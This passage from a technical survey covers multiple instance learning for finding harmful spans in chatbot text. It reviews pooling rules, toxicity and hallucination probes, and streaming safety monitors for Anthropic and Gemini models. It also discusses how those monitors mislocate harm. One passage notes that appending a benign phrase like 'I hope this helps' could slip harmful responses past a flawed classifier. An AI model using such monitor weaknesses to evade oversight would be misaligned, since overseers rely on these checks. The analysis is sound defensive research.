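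Noisy-or also treats neighboring moments as independent evidence, although a false alarm usually covers several in a row. In one example from the speech experiment, seven consecutive steps wrongly scored above 0.999. This mistake adds 15.5 to the loss under max pooling and would add at least 48 under noisy-or. Wang and colleagues conclude that noisy-or penalizes false alarms too heavily and misses too lightly. The problem is smaller when scoring sentences instead of tokens, because a response has far fewer sentences.

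*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) tested max, mean, attention, linear softmax and exponential softmax pooling on audio clips of vehicles and warning signals. Max pooling had the highest precision: 49% of the one-second segments it marked as containing a sound did contain it. But it found only 28% of the segments that contained a sound. Mean pooling had a precision of 36% and found 49% of the segments, while attention had a precision of 37% and found 44%. Linear softmax had the best balance, with a precision of 46% and 42% of the segments found.

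Attention pooling showed the weakness that its gradients predict. One clip contained a bicycle but no bus. The attention classifier correctly predicted no bus for the whole clip, but it gave the bus a high score for about two seconds and put most of its attention weight on a different moment, where the score was low. Such false alarms were common throughout the data. Measuring only whole-clip accuracy would not have revealed them, because attention, mean and linear softmax pooling were within one percentage point of each other.

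The arithmetic of the pooling rules is the same for text as for audio, and two text classifiers can also agree about whole responses while disagreeing about their parts. However, sentences differ from seconds of audio, and a modern language model represents context far better than these networks did.

### MIL-Decoding: steering a model away from toxic words

*MIL-Decoding* (Zhang and Wan, 2023) used MIL to stop a language model from writing toxic text. The model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that often produced insults and obscenities.

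Their training data came from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, each with a single label of toxic or non-toxic. After they dropped comments shorter than 5 tokens or longer than 200, about 2 million non-toxic comments and 250,000 toxic ones remained. The MIL network processes a comment in both directions, so each token's representation includes context from before and after it. The network then computes a toxicity score for each token, and a second network takes the sequence of scores and predicts the comment's label.

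The second network replaces a pooling rule. Because it is learned, it is more flexible than max or noisy-or, but it doesn't have to satisfy the standard assumption. It could learn to classify a comment as toxic from a pattern of middling scores, none high enough to identify a toxic word.

To write text, GPT-2 first proposes its k most likely next tokens. The MIL network adds each candidate to the text so far and scores it as the last token. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, converts the candidates' scores into a distribution. Values below a threshold of 0.1 become zero, and a second softmax gives the toxicity distribution P_tox. The system then draws the next token from

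softmax(P_LM − λP_tox),

where P_LM is GPT-2's own distribution and λ = 2.5 sets how strongly toxicity counts against a candidate. GPT-2 itself doesn't change. The MIL network works under a handicap at this stage, because it learned from complete comments but has to score each candidate without any text after it.

Zhang and Wan sampled 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, generated 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. The reported probability that a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation (one scoring 0.5 or more) was 0.35 for plain GPT-2, 0.14 for the best competing method, and 0.07 for MIL-Decoding. These figures need some caution, because the paper also reports that the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations averaged 0.81 for plain GPT-2. If only 35% of prompts produced a toxic continuation,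 that average could be at most 0.675, so one of the two measures must differ from its description. Human raters also found MIL-Decoding's text less toxic, rating it 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.52 for GPT-2's.

The text became less fluent. Its perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 34.28 to 42.13, and human fluency ratings fell from 3.76 to 3.25 out of 5. In one example, the system avoided an obscene insult after "like a" but wrote "rejecter" instead, which made no sense. Zhang and Wan suggest that when a toxic word is the natural continuation, the remaining candidates are about equally unlikely, so the system may pick one that doesn't fit. Because their method considers only the next token, it can't steer toward a different sentence earlier.

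For localization, the token scores are more interesting than the cleaner text. Zhang and Wan found that words next to a toxic word tend to get raised scores too, and they introduced the threshold of 0.1 partly to limit this effect. They attribute it to the toxic context and to the type of network they used. The network also gave a high score to "ucker", from the name Tucker, probably because the same letters often occur in swearwords. Zhang and Wan show such examples but don't compare the scores with words that people marked as toxic, so we don't know how often the network gave a high score to the wrong token.

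All the continuations had at most 20 tokens, about one sentence. In a text that short, it matters little if a word's score spills over to the next few words. The experiment didn't test whether the scores would stay useful in a response of several hundred words, where the network would have to find the harmful sentence among many harmless ones.

### HaMI: finding the tokens behind a false answer

More recently, *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) applied MIL to the internal activations of a language model. Its method, HaMI, detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A false answer resembles a harmful one in that the problem may be confined to a small part of the text, such as a wrong name or number, while the rest is fine.

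HaMI is a probe with two layers. It reads the activations at each token and returns a score f(hᵢ), and top-k pooling turns these scores into a score for the answer. The value of k is a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one. The main part of the loss is

1 − (mean of the top-k scores in a false answer) + (mean of the top-k scores in a correct answer).

Training raises the scores of the k most suspicious tokens in each false answer and lowers those of the k most suspicious in each correct one. Choosing k means guessing how much of an answer is wrong. If k is a tenth of the tokens, it would be 7 for the paracetamol answer, counting each of its 65 words as one token. The wrong phrase, "four tablets every two hours", has five words, so even with a perfect ranking, training would also raise the scores of two other words. In FineHarm, about a third of the words in harmful responses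 are marked harmful, so a tenth would be too few.

Niu and colleagues add a second term, (f(hᵢ) − f(hᵢ₋₁))², which penalizes differences between the scores of neighboring tokens. They reason that each token depends on those before it, so scores should change gradually. This discourages isolated spikes, but it also blurs the edges of the harmful part. Suppose the score has to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A single step adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the penalty, while four steps of 0.2 add only 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The penalty is therefore lower for a gradual rise, which raises the scores of harmless tokens beside the harmful ones. This also happened in MIL-Decoding, but as a side effect, whereas here the loss directly encourages it.

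The researchers tested HaMI on four sets of factual questions, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each answer was correct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one (guessing gives 0.5). On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, the basic version of HaMI reached 0.854, compared with 0.835 for the best competing probe. A fuller version, which also uses the consistency of several answers to the same question, reached 0.897.

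Choosing the tokens adaptively helped only a little. When Niu and colleagues replaced top-k selection with the last token of the answer, AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.890, and across four comparisons the average loss was about two points. The last token's activations evidently carry much information about the whole answer. This helps detection but complicates localization, because a classifier can classify an answer correctly from a token that isn't itself wrong. An example in the paper shows high scores on the tokens that state the answer, but the reported tests measure only how well HaMI classifies whole answers. The answers were also short, averaging between 10 and 18 tokens.

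### Pooling before scoring

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, found that a detector can do as well as HaMI without scoring any token. Their network computes 256 features for each token from the model's activations. For each feature separately, it keeps only the highest value that occurs anywhere in the answer:

vⱼ = max over i of uᵢⱼ,

where uᵢⱼ is the value of feature j at token i. A weighted sum of the 256 maxima, z = Σ wⱼvⱼ, then gives one score for the whole answer. Ilse and colleagues call this the embedding-level approach, as opposed to the instance-level approach of scoring each part and then pooling the scores.

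Fujikawa and Sato compared their detector with HaMI on three language models and four sets of questions. It beat the basic version of HaMI in all twelve combinations and did about as well as the version that needs repeated answers. It was also much faster than that version. With Llama-3.1-8B, generating and checking an answer took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.73 seconds for HaMI.

Its advantage over HaMI was larger on long answers (median length about 740 tokens). For answers by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.711 for HaMI and at most 0.647 for probes that read a single fixed position. So the last token alone is not enough to judge a long answer, even if it nearly is for a short one. Mean pooling of the features did almost as well at 0.759, and on a 70-billion-parameter model it tied with max pooling at 0.739. One possible reason is that an answer counted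 as hallucinated only if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it were unsupported. Mean pooling suits a label based on the proportion of errors better than it suits the standard assumption that one error is enough.

The network has to compute each token's features before pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations and computed features afterward, AUROC on one set of trivia questions fell from 0.937 to 0.880. Computing features first lets the network detect patterns within one token's activations before the maximum mixes values from different tokens.

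The embedding-level approach has the advantage that it can combine evidence from separate places. For example, a detector might have two features, one for mentions of paracetamol and one for very short intervals between doses, and flag a text if their maxima add up to more than 3. If the first sentence of an answer has values of 2 for paracetamol and 0 for intervals, and the fourth has 0 and 2, the maxima add up to 4 and the detector flags the answer. If it scored each sentence separately, both would get 2 and the answer would pass. Computing the sentence scores from a language model's activations can partly fix this, because the activations at the fourth sentence may already carry the information that the drug is paracetamol.

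The detector flags the combination but gives neither sentence its own harm score, which a service could use to decide what to remove. A developer can partly trace the result back. Each maximum comes from a particular token, so the developer can credit that token with wⱼvⱼ, and the credits add up to exactly z. These credits accurately reflect the calculation but are a poor estimate of how much each part contributes. If two sentences state the same dangerous dose, the one with the slightly higher feature value gets all the credit, although removing it would barely change the score. Fujikawa and Sato list locating errors at the token level as future work.

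Attention can partly recover scores for the parts of a response. Ilse and colleagues pool the representations before scoring the response, but they keep the attention weights and propose them as a proxy for the parts' scores. They also cite earlier findings that instance-level scores are often inaccurate and that different MIL methods disagree about which instances are positive. Attention weights always add up to 1, so some sentence gets the largest weight even in a completely harmless response. The weights can therefore rank the sentences of a response but can't show whether any of them is harmful.

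## When response labels cannot identify the harmful part

A developer may want a classifier to label new responses, their parts, or both. A classifier can label every new response correctly and still be wrong about every harmful part, as a small example proves.

### A greeting that fits the labels

Suppose a developer has 200 answers about paracetamol, each six sentences long. Half are harmful, and each harmful one recommends a dangerous dose in exactly one sentence. The harmful answers all came from an older, chattier version of the chatbot, so they also open with "Great question!" None of the harmless answers contains that phrase.

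Three scorers fit these labels. The dose scorer gives 1 to the dangerous sentence and 0 to everything else. The greeting scorer gives 1 to "Great question!" and 0 to everything else. The third gives 1 to both. With max pooling, all three give 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to every harmless one, so their loss is zero. The first two also tie under any other pooling rule that ignores the order of the scores, because each gives a harmful answer one score of 1 and five scores of 0.

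Collecting more answers from the same two chatbots wouldn't help, and neither would testing on new answers, because the greeting scorer would classify those perfectly too. But it marks only the harmless greeting, so a service that deleted the marked sentence would still leave the dose in the answer.

A set of parts fits the labels if every harmful response contains at least one member of the set and no harmless response contains any. Response-level labels can't distinguish between two sets that meet this condition. Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, describe the same problem with pictures. If spoons and forks always appear together, labels on whole pictures can't identify which of the two objects the labels are about. Sabato and Tishby (2011) give a simpler example in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*.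 If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, and the labels contain no information about which instance is which.

### What learning theory guarantees

Theorems about MIL usually concern PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A problem is PAC-learnable if an algorithm, given enough examples, can with high probability bring its error below any chosen level. It matters whether the error is counted over bags or over instances.

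Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), gave an early guarantee that covers instances. They reduced MIL to ordinary learning with one-sided noise, meaning that only one of the two classes ever gets wrong labels. To see how this works, take one random part from each response and give it the response's label. A harmful part always gets the correct label, because any response that contains it is harmful. A harmless part gets the wrong label if some other part of its response is harmful. If a response has r parts, each harmful with probability q regardless of the others, this happens with probability

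1 − (1 − q)^(r−1).

In a response of six sentences with q = 0.05, a harmless sentence has a 23% chance of being labeled harmful because of another sentence. In a response of 400 words with q = 0.01, the chance for a harmless word is 98%. This much noise slows learning but does not prevent it, because the noise rate is the same for every harmless part and harmful parts are never mislabeled. An algorithm that tolerates such noise will therefore learn to label parts, and max pooling can turn its part labels into response labels. If the algorithm is wrong about a share ε of parts, max pooling is wrong about at most a share rε of responses of r parts.

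The proof assumes that all instances in all bags are independent draws from a single distribution. The greeting violates this assumption because it always appears with a dangerous dose.

Doran and Ray replaced independence with a weaker condition. Each bag may have its own distribution of instances, but at least a share γ of the occurrences of every negative instance must be in negative bags, where γ is greater than zero. Their algorithm picks a classifier that marks nothing in the negative bags and as much as possible in the positive ones. To label instances with error at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of examples on the order of

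(1/εγ) · (d log(1/εγ) + log(1/δ)),

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifier is. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, this bound rises more than fiftyfold. For the greeting γ is zero, and no number of examples is enough.

The same paper shows that copying each bag's label to all its instances can produce a good ranking, even though it produces bad labels. Suppose the greeting occurs in 90 harmful answers and 10 harmless ones, while the dangerous dose occurs only in harmful answers. A classifier trained on copied labels should score the greeting at 0.9 and the dose at 1. A threshold of 0.5 would mark both as harmful, but the dose still ranks first. In experiments on data with known instance labels, Doran and Ray found that classifiers trained this way had poor accuracy but often ranked instances very well. So despite its false alarms, copying can help a developer who only needs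 to know which sentence to check first. The result assumes that a harmful part is harmful wherever it occurs, which isn't true of a slur, since a history lesson can quote one harmlessly.

Sabato and Tishby dropped the restrictions on how the instances in a bag relate to each other, but their guarantee covers only classifying bags, not the instances in them. They proved that the number of labeled bags needed grows at most like a power of the logarithm of bag size. For yes-or-no classifiers, it grows logarithmically. This is because a family of classifiers can't label m bags of r instances in more ways than it can label the mr instances inside them. The number of ways to label the instances grows like a power of mr, and the number of bags needed depends on the logarithm of that number. Splitting a response into 400 words instead of 20 sentences multiplies the number of parts by 20 but only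 doubles its logarithm.

The theorem is useful for classifying long responses, but it doesn't help find the harmful sentence, a problem the paper explicitly sets aside. The greeting scorer satisfies the theorem as well as the dose scorer does. In *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, Goel and Klivans (2017) later gave fast algorithms for learning some kinds of classifier, even when the instances in a bag have different distributions, but these algorithms also guarantee only correct labels for future bags.

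Some methods do aim at instances directly. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, estimate a classifier's loss on instances without having any instance labels. If L(f(x), y) is the loss of classifier f on instance x when the true label is y, and π₀ is the share of instances that are negative, the estimate is

(mean of L(f(x), 1) over all instances) + π₀ · (mean of L(f(x), 0) − L(f(x), 1) over instances in negative bags).

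The formula treats every instance as positive, then uses the negative bags to correct for those that aren't. It is right on average if the negative instances in positive bags have the same distribution as those in negative bags. Peng and Zhang report results close to those of a classifier trained on instance labels, but they built their bags by drawing up to nine images or newsgroup texts at random, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

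In the paracetamol example, 100 of the 1,200 sentences are harmful, so π₀ is 11/12. Counting each wrong label as a loss of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Scorer | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting only | 0 | 1/6 |
| Both | −1/12 | 1/12 |

The estimate can't separate the dose from the greeting, and it gives a lower loss to the scorer that marks both. A true loss can't be negative, so the negative estimate here at least shows that the assumption behind it is false. This warning would be easier to miss in real data, where π₀ is itself a guess.

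Asking raters what share of a response is harmful would add information. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) shows that, under some conditions, a model that predicts such shares well also predicts the labels of individual instances well. But the share wouldn't identify the harmful sentence here, because it would be one sixth whether that sentence was the greeting or the dose.

### Why text breaks the assumptions

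Dependence between the parts of a text is most harmful to the method when harmless wording occurs together with harm, which can easily happen by accident. For example, a developer might collect dangerous requests and pair each with one response that complies and one that refuses. "Here are the steps" would then appear only in harmful responses, along with almost everything else that distinguishes an answer from a refusal. γ would be zero for all of this wording.

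Taken literally, Doran and Ray's condition fails for most long sentences, because few of them occur more than once. So a classifier has to detect that a sentence in a harmful response is similar to sentences in harmless ones. Its ability to do this depends on how it represents text, which the theorems don't cover.

Transformers, which include nearly all modern language models, add another difficulty because their activations at each token also carry information about the text before it. The instance that MIL labels is therefore the entire text up to a token, rather than the token alone. This is probably why HaMI did almost as well when it read only the last token of an answer. A scorer that reads these activations could give 1 to the final full stop of every harmful answer and 0 to every other token. It would fit the labels perfectly without relying on a greeting, but in the original paracetamol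 answer its only high score would be two sentences after the harm.

Jang and Kwon argue in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024) that a network can't reliably label an instance if its prediction for that instance draws on the rest of the bag. This rules out networks that pool features before scoring, and networks that multiply each instance's features by attention weights computed from the whole bag. They favor "conjunctive pooling", which scores each instance from its own features and then applies the attention weights to the scores. In a transformer, however, each token's features already include information from other tokens before pooling.

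Jang and Kwon also conclude that conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels even when the instances in a bag depend on each other. That can't be true without further conditions, because conjunctive pooling can fit the response labels as easily by marking the greeting as harmful as by marking the dose. Their setup pairs each training instance only with its bag's label, so the theorem doesn't show which instance is responsible for that label.

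### Tests with planted evidence

Researchers can find out what a classifier relies on by planting a misleading clue in its training data and moving the clue at test time. Raff and Holt (2023) did this in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, using artificial bags of random 16-number vectors. They trained five prominent neural networks for MIL on 100,000 bags each and tested each on 10,000.

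Their presence test checks whether a network follows the basic rule that a bag is positive only because of something it contains. Every positive bag has between one and four positive instances among meaningless background ones. In training, every negative bag also has one conspicuous instance, the bait. At test time the bait moves to the positive bags. The rule requires a network to ignore the bait, so one that has instead learned "no bait means positive" labels the test bags backwards. For a chatbot, the training data might have "I hope this helps" in every harmless response and in no harmful one, so a classifier learns to treat the phrase's absence as a sign of harm. Anyone could then get a harmful response past the classifier by adding the phrase. Raff and Holt note that attackers have similarly beaten commercial antivirus software by adding inconsequential content to malicious files.

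In the other two tests, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, much as a text might be dangerous only if it combines paracetamol with a very short interval between doses. One of these tests again includes bait. The other checks whether the network merely counts instances, by giving negative bags one or two copies of a single kind in training but 35 to 40 copies at test time.

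A network fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training but below 0.5 on the test bags. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the network usually ranks a positive bag below a negative one. The table gives the AUROC on the test bags. The last two rows show less widely used networks that Raff and Holt tested for comparison.

| Network | Presence | Two kinds, with bait | Two kinds, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
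| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| MIL-Pooling (attention) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |

In the presence test, four of the five prominent networks classified every training bag correctly and every test bag incorrectly. One of them, MIL-Pooling, is the attention method of Ilse and colleagues. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but its training AUROC was 0.495, so it seems to have learned nothing. The older mi-Net, which uses max pooling, passed the presence test but failed the other two, as expected of a network designed for cases where a single instance is enough to make a bag positive.

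Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method is sound, as Raff and Holt emphasize. A method that copies bag labels to instances also passed the presence test, with an AUROC of 0.998. The tests also measure only predictions for whole bags, and their bait misleads methods through its absence. A greeting present in every harmful response would mislead mi-Net as well, because taking the highest score doesn't distinguish between two equally reliable signs of a harmful response.

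### Attention as evidence of location

Developers often use attention weights to locate the evidence. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) measured how accurately the weights do this. They trained attention networks on bags of 250 instances, built from random vectors, handwritten digits or measurements of tumor cells, using only the bag labels. They knew which instances mattered, so they could calculate an AUROC for how well the weights ranked those instances above the rest.

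In problems that follow the standard multiple-instance learning assumption, the average was 0.75 for random vectors, 0.80 for digits and 0.76 for cells. For random vectors, it fell to 0.59 when a bag had to contain two kinds of instance to be positive. Attention is therefore usually informative but far from precise.

The averages hide some failures that a developer with only bag labels could not detect. Haab and colleagues trained each of their best network designs 100 times with different random starting values. On the standard problem with random vectors, every network classified all the validation bags correctly. Yet for one design, the networks' scores for locating important instances differed by as much as 0.74. A developer could not have used bag accuracy to choose the better networks, because it was the same for all of them.

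Averaging the attention of 20 networks with different designs eliminated bad results (scores of 0.65 or below) in the standard problems and reduced them from 69% to 15% in the hardest problem. Averaging works when networks make different mistakes, so it would not help if they all learned to rely on the same greeting because it was easier to recognize than a dangerous dose.

The standard problems were also easier than finding one bad sentence in a chatbot's answer, because about half the instances in a positive bag were important. Haab and colleagues found similar results with other proportions, except when one type of instance was extremely rare or the bags were very small. Responses with one harmful sentence out of six, or a few harmful words out of 400, may well be among these exceptions.

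### How much span labels add

*MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) compares the two kinds of label on real Urdu text. Annotators marked the toxic words in 14,342 social media posts, news texts and YouTube texts, 54% of which were toxic. The best model, which was trained on these marks, reached an F1 of 60.0% on tokens. A system trained only on a toxic or non-toxic label for each text reached 53.8%.

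That system has two parts. A generator selects some of the tokens, and a second network has to classify the text from the selected tokens alone. Training minimizes

classification loss + λ · (number of selected tokens),

where λ sets the price of each token. The price keeps the generator from selecting everything, but it doesn't favor the correct tokens over others that predict the label equally well. In the paracetamol example, it would favor the greeting, which has two words, over "four tablets every two hours", which has five.

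The whole-text labels are much cheaper and lost a seemingly modest 6.2 points, but marking the words in fewer than 3,000 short texts was about as useful. When Arshad and colleagues trained their supervised model on only a fifth of the data, 2,868 texts, it still scored 53.5%. Marking more texts had diminishing returns, and the last fifth of the data added only 0.7 points.

The gap could be much larger for chatbot responses. The Urdu texts average seven to nine tokens, according to the dataset description (a later passage gives 102, which may be a count of characters). Most of the toxic texts contain a single toxic span, and many of the insults are explicit. A generator choosing among eight words can make few wrong selections, but in a response of several hundred words, many more harmless phrases could happen to fit the labels.

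### What makes the harmful part identifiable

The simplest remedy is to add harmless responses that contain the suspicious wording. In the paracetamol example, the two kinds of response missing from the training data have different effects:

| Added response | Label | Dose scorer | Greeting scorer | Scorer that marks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose without greeting | harmful | fits | wrong | fits |
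| Greeting without dose | harmless | fits | wrong | wrong |

Only the harmless response rules out both bad scorers. Collecting more varied harmful responses would not rule out a scorer that marks both the greeting and the dose, and such a scorer would block friendly answers. One harmless response is enough in principle, but training tolerates occasional errors, so the greeting needs to be reasonably common among the harmless responses. Refusals work poorly here because they share little wording with the answers they replace. Harmless answers from the same chatbot on the same topics are better, and they may also keep a model from treating harmless cues as reasons to refuse.

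With this remedy, developers may not know which wording is misleading. Edited pairs avoid the problem. The developer changes one sentence of a harmful response and has a rater judge the new version. If replacing a dangerous dose with a safe one makes the answer harmless, then under the standard assumption every unchanged sentence is harmless, including the greeting, which nobody had to suspect beforehand. Gu and colleagues built pairs of agent records that are identical until one breaks the rules, and these pairs show in the same way that the shared steps are harmless.

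Raters can also use edited pairs to find harm that has not yet been located. If exactly one of 21 sentences is harmful, a rater can judge a version with about half of them removed, repeat this on whichever half must contain the harm, and find the sentence in at most five judgments. This works only if the shortened versions still make sense. Removing the sentence that names the drug, for example, could make the dose impossible to judge. The method also fails when the harm comes from several parts together. In the case of the leaked file, removing any one of the three steps makes the record harmless, which makes the other two seem harmless as well.

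The edits must not add wording that identifies the edited responses. If a language model rewrites every dangerous sentence and always adds "as directed", that phrase will appear only in harmless responses, like the bait in the presence test.

The most direct remedy is to add a few span labels. An annotator who marks the dose and leaves the greeting unmarked in one response identifies the harmful part, which thousands of response-level labels could not do. Arshad and colleagues didn't test combining a few marked texts with many whole-text labels, so their results don't show how much this would help. But a developer needs some marked responses anyway, if only for testing. The greeting scorer classifies every whole response correctly, but marking the harmful sentence in even a handful of them would reveal that it flags the wrong part.

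## Monitors trained on one label per conversation

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both trained monitors on labels that each cover a whole text. These monitors are probes, which reuse activations the language model already computes, so running them takes very little extra computation. Both companies report that their probes are good at flagging harmful texts, but neither tested whether the probes find the harmful part of a text.

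### Two answers that begin alike

Suppose a training set contains the dangerous paracetamol answer and a corrected version with a safe dose. The two are identical up to "The right dose for an adult is". A probe that reads only the text so far has to give each token in this shared beginning the same score p in both answers. If the developer copies each answer's label to all its tokens, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a shared token is

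−log p − log(1 − p).

The first term comes from the harmful answer and falls as p rises, while the second comes from the harmless answer and rises with p. Their sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the score of a harmless beginning toward 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for streaming monitors, because a single score above the threshold ends the response.

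Even as a forecast, 0.5 is right only for this evenly balanced training set. Developers often balance harmful and harmless examples, as Ant Group did for the monitor described in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). If only one in a thousand real answers with this beginning recommends a dangerous dose, the right forecast is 0.001.

### Weighting the loss by the scores

Anthropic's probe is trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each label covers a whole exchange, both the user's side and the chatbot's. In the main experiments the labels were scores from a larger classifier, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer of the model by learned weights and sums the results to get a logit zₜ.

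Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways. They average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and they weight the loss at each token by a softmax of these averages:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

BCE is the cross-entropy loss at one token, y is the label of the exchange, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Anthropic set τ to 1.

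Take an answer with averaged logits of −4, −4, −1 and 3 at four points. Their exponentials are 0.018, 0.018, 0.368 and 20.086, which add up to 20.490. Dividing each by the sum gives the weights:

| Averaged logit | Probability of harm | Weight | Loss if labeled harmful | Loss if labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 4.018 | 0.018 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 4.018 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 1.313 | 0.313 |
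| 3 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| Plain average | | | 2.350 | 0.850 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.078 | 2.994 |

If the answer is harmful and the harm comes at the end, these scores are about right. The plain average nevertheless gives a loss of 2.35, almost all of it because the probe correctly treats the beginning as harmless. The weights reduce the loss to 0.08. If the answer is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weights raise the loss from 0.85 to 2.99. The higher loss suits a streaming monitor because one false alarm blocks the rest of a good answer.

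The weights also keep the score low for a beginning that harmless and harmful answers share. In a harmless answer with a logit of −4 at all four points, each point has a weight of 0.25. In the harmful answer, the same beginning has a weight of 0.001. If we treat the weights as constants, the harmless answer pushes the beginning's logit down by 0.25 × 0.018 = 0.0045, while the harmful answer pushes it up by about 0.0009. The downward push is five times as strong, so the score keeps falling instead of settling at 0.5. *SingProbe Technical Report* attributes this to the weights adding up to 1 within each response, which makes a harmless beginning count for more when nothing harmful follows it.

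At the start of training, however, the probe's scores don't yet separate harmful tokens from harmless ones. If all its logits in a harmful response are equal, every token gets the same weight, which amounts to copying the response's label to each token. Comparison with harmless responses should then move the weight toward the dose. But if a harmless token happens to start with a high score, it gets most of the weight, and training raises its score further.

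To try to prevent this, SingProbe weights all tokens equally until the predicted probabilities are spread out enough. This protects against random noise early in training, but not against wording that fits the labels perfectly, such as the greeting.

*ADTGuard* changes the training targets instead of the weights. During the first pass through the data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1. On later passes, the targets also depend on where the response's scores rose during the previous pass. If the scores for four tokens were 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, a quarter of the rise came at the third token and the rest at the fourth, which gives a running total of 0, 0, 0.25 and 1. Each token's new target is a mixture of 1 and its running total, and the running total's share grows during training. Tokens in harmless responses always have a target of 0.

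This also lets the beginning of a harmful response keep a low score. The running total never falls, so the targets mark only where the harm starts, and everything after the dose stays at 1, including the warning about children. But the targets come from the monitor's own earlier scores, so if those scores rose at the greeting, the next pass trains the monitor to place the start of the harm there.

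### Weighting losses instead of pooling predictions

Anthropic's method resembles multiple instance learning in that the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight for a harmful label. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token has any weight, much as in max pooling. When τ is very large, all tokens count equally, as they do when a developer copies the label to every token.

But MIL usually pools the parts into one prediction. *Safe responses matter* (2026), for example, uses attention to pool token representations in models that handle images and text. Cunningham and colleagues instead compute a separate loss at every token and apply the weights to those losses. The losses therefore apply to the same running scores that later determine whether the monitor stops.

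Attention pooling can leave a harmless part with a high score but little weight. Anthropic's method avoids this weakness by computing the weights from the scores, so a high score in a harmless exchange always has a large weight. Like attention pooling, though, it can still pick out the greeting.

Averaging logits over 16 tokens removes isolated errors but makes short harmful passages harder to locate. One stray logit of 20 among fifteen logits of −4 gives an average of −2.5, which still counts as harmless. But if the five words in "four tablets every two hours" are one token each and the other eleven tokens in the window have logits of −4, the five have to average more than 8.8 to bring the window's average above zero. Cunningham and colleagues expect harmful content to produce consistent evidence across neighboring tokens. That is reasonable for instructions that run to several paragraphs,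 but less so for one wrong dose.

The averaging also delays the alarm. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 at the onset, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens steadily less influence and requires storing only one number. This average blurs the onset in a similar way.

### What the ablation measured

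Cunningham and colleagues tested each change by training probes without it. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information from a model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. To keep the comparison fair, they set each probe's threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

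Averaging the probe's logits or weighting its loss lowered the attack success rate, and doing both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

They also tried replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far, to imitate a real monitor, which can't take back a decision to stop. Both this method and a version that introduced the change gradually during training did worse than the weighted loss. They note that only the highest-scoring token receives any training signal, which can make optimization difficult. The method also does little to help with the shared beginning. In the four-point example the logits never fall, so the highest so far is always the current one, and the loss on the harmful answer is 2.35, the same as with the plain average.

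All these results measure whether the probe flagged an exchange at all. An attack counted as blocked wherever the flag came, whether on the first word of the response or after the dangerous material. The paper acknowledges that counting late flags may underestimate how many attacks succeeded. The ablation is good evidence that concentrating the loss on a few tokens catches more harmful exchanges for the same number of refusals in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether those tokens were the harmful ones.

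### Averages and maxima in very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts rather than responses. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on very long ones, some with around a million tokens. Most of each long prompt was ordinary code. To make some of these prompts harmful, the researchers inserted a harmful request at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

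Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 0.1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, close to the −1 the prompt would score without the request.

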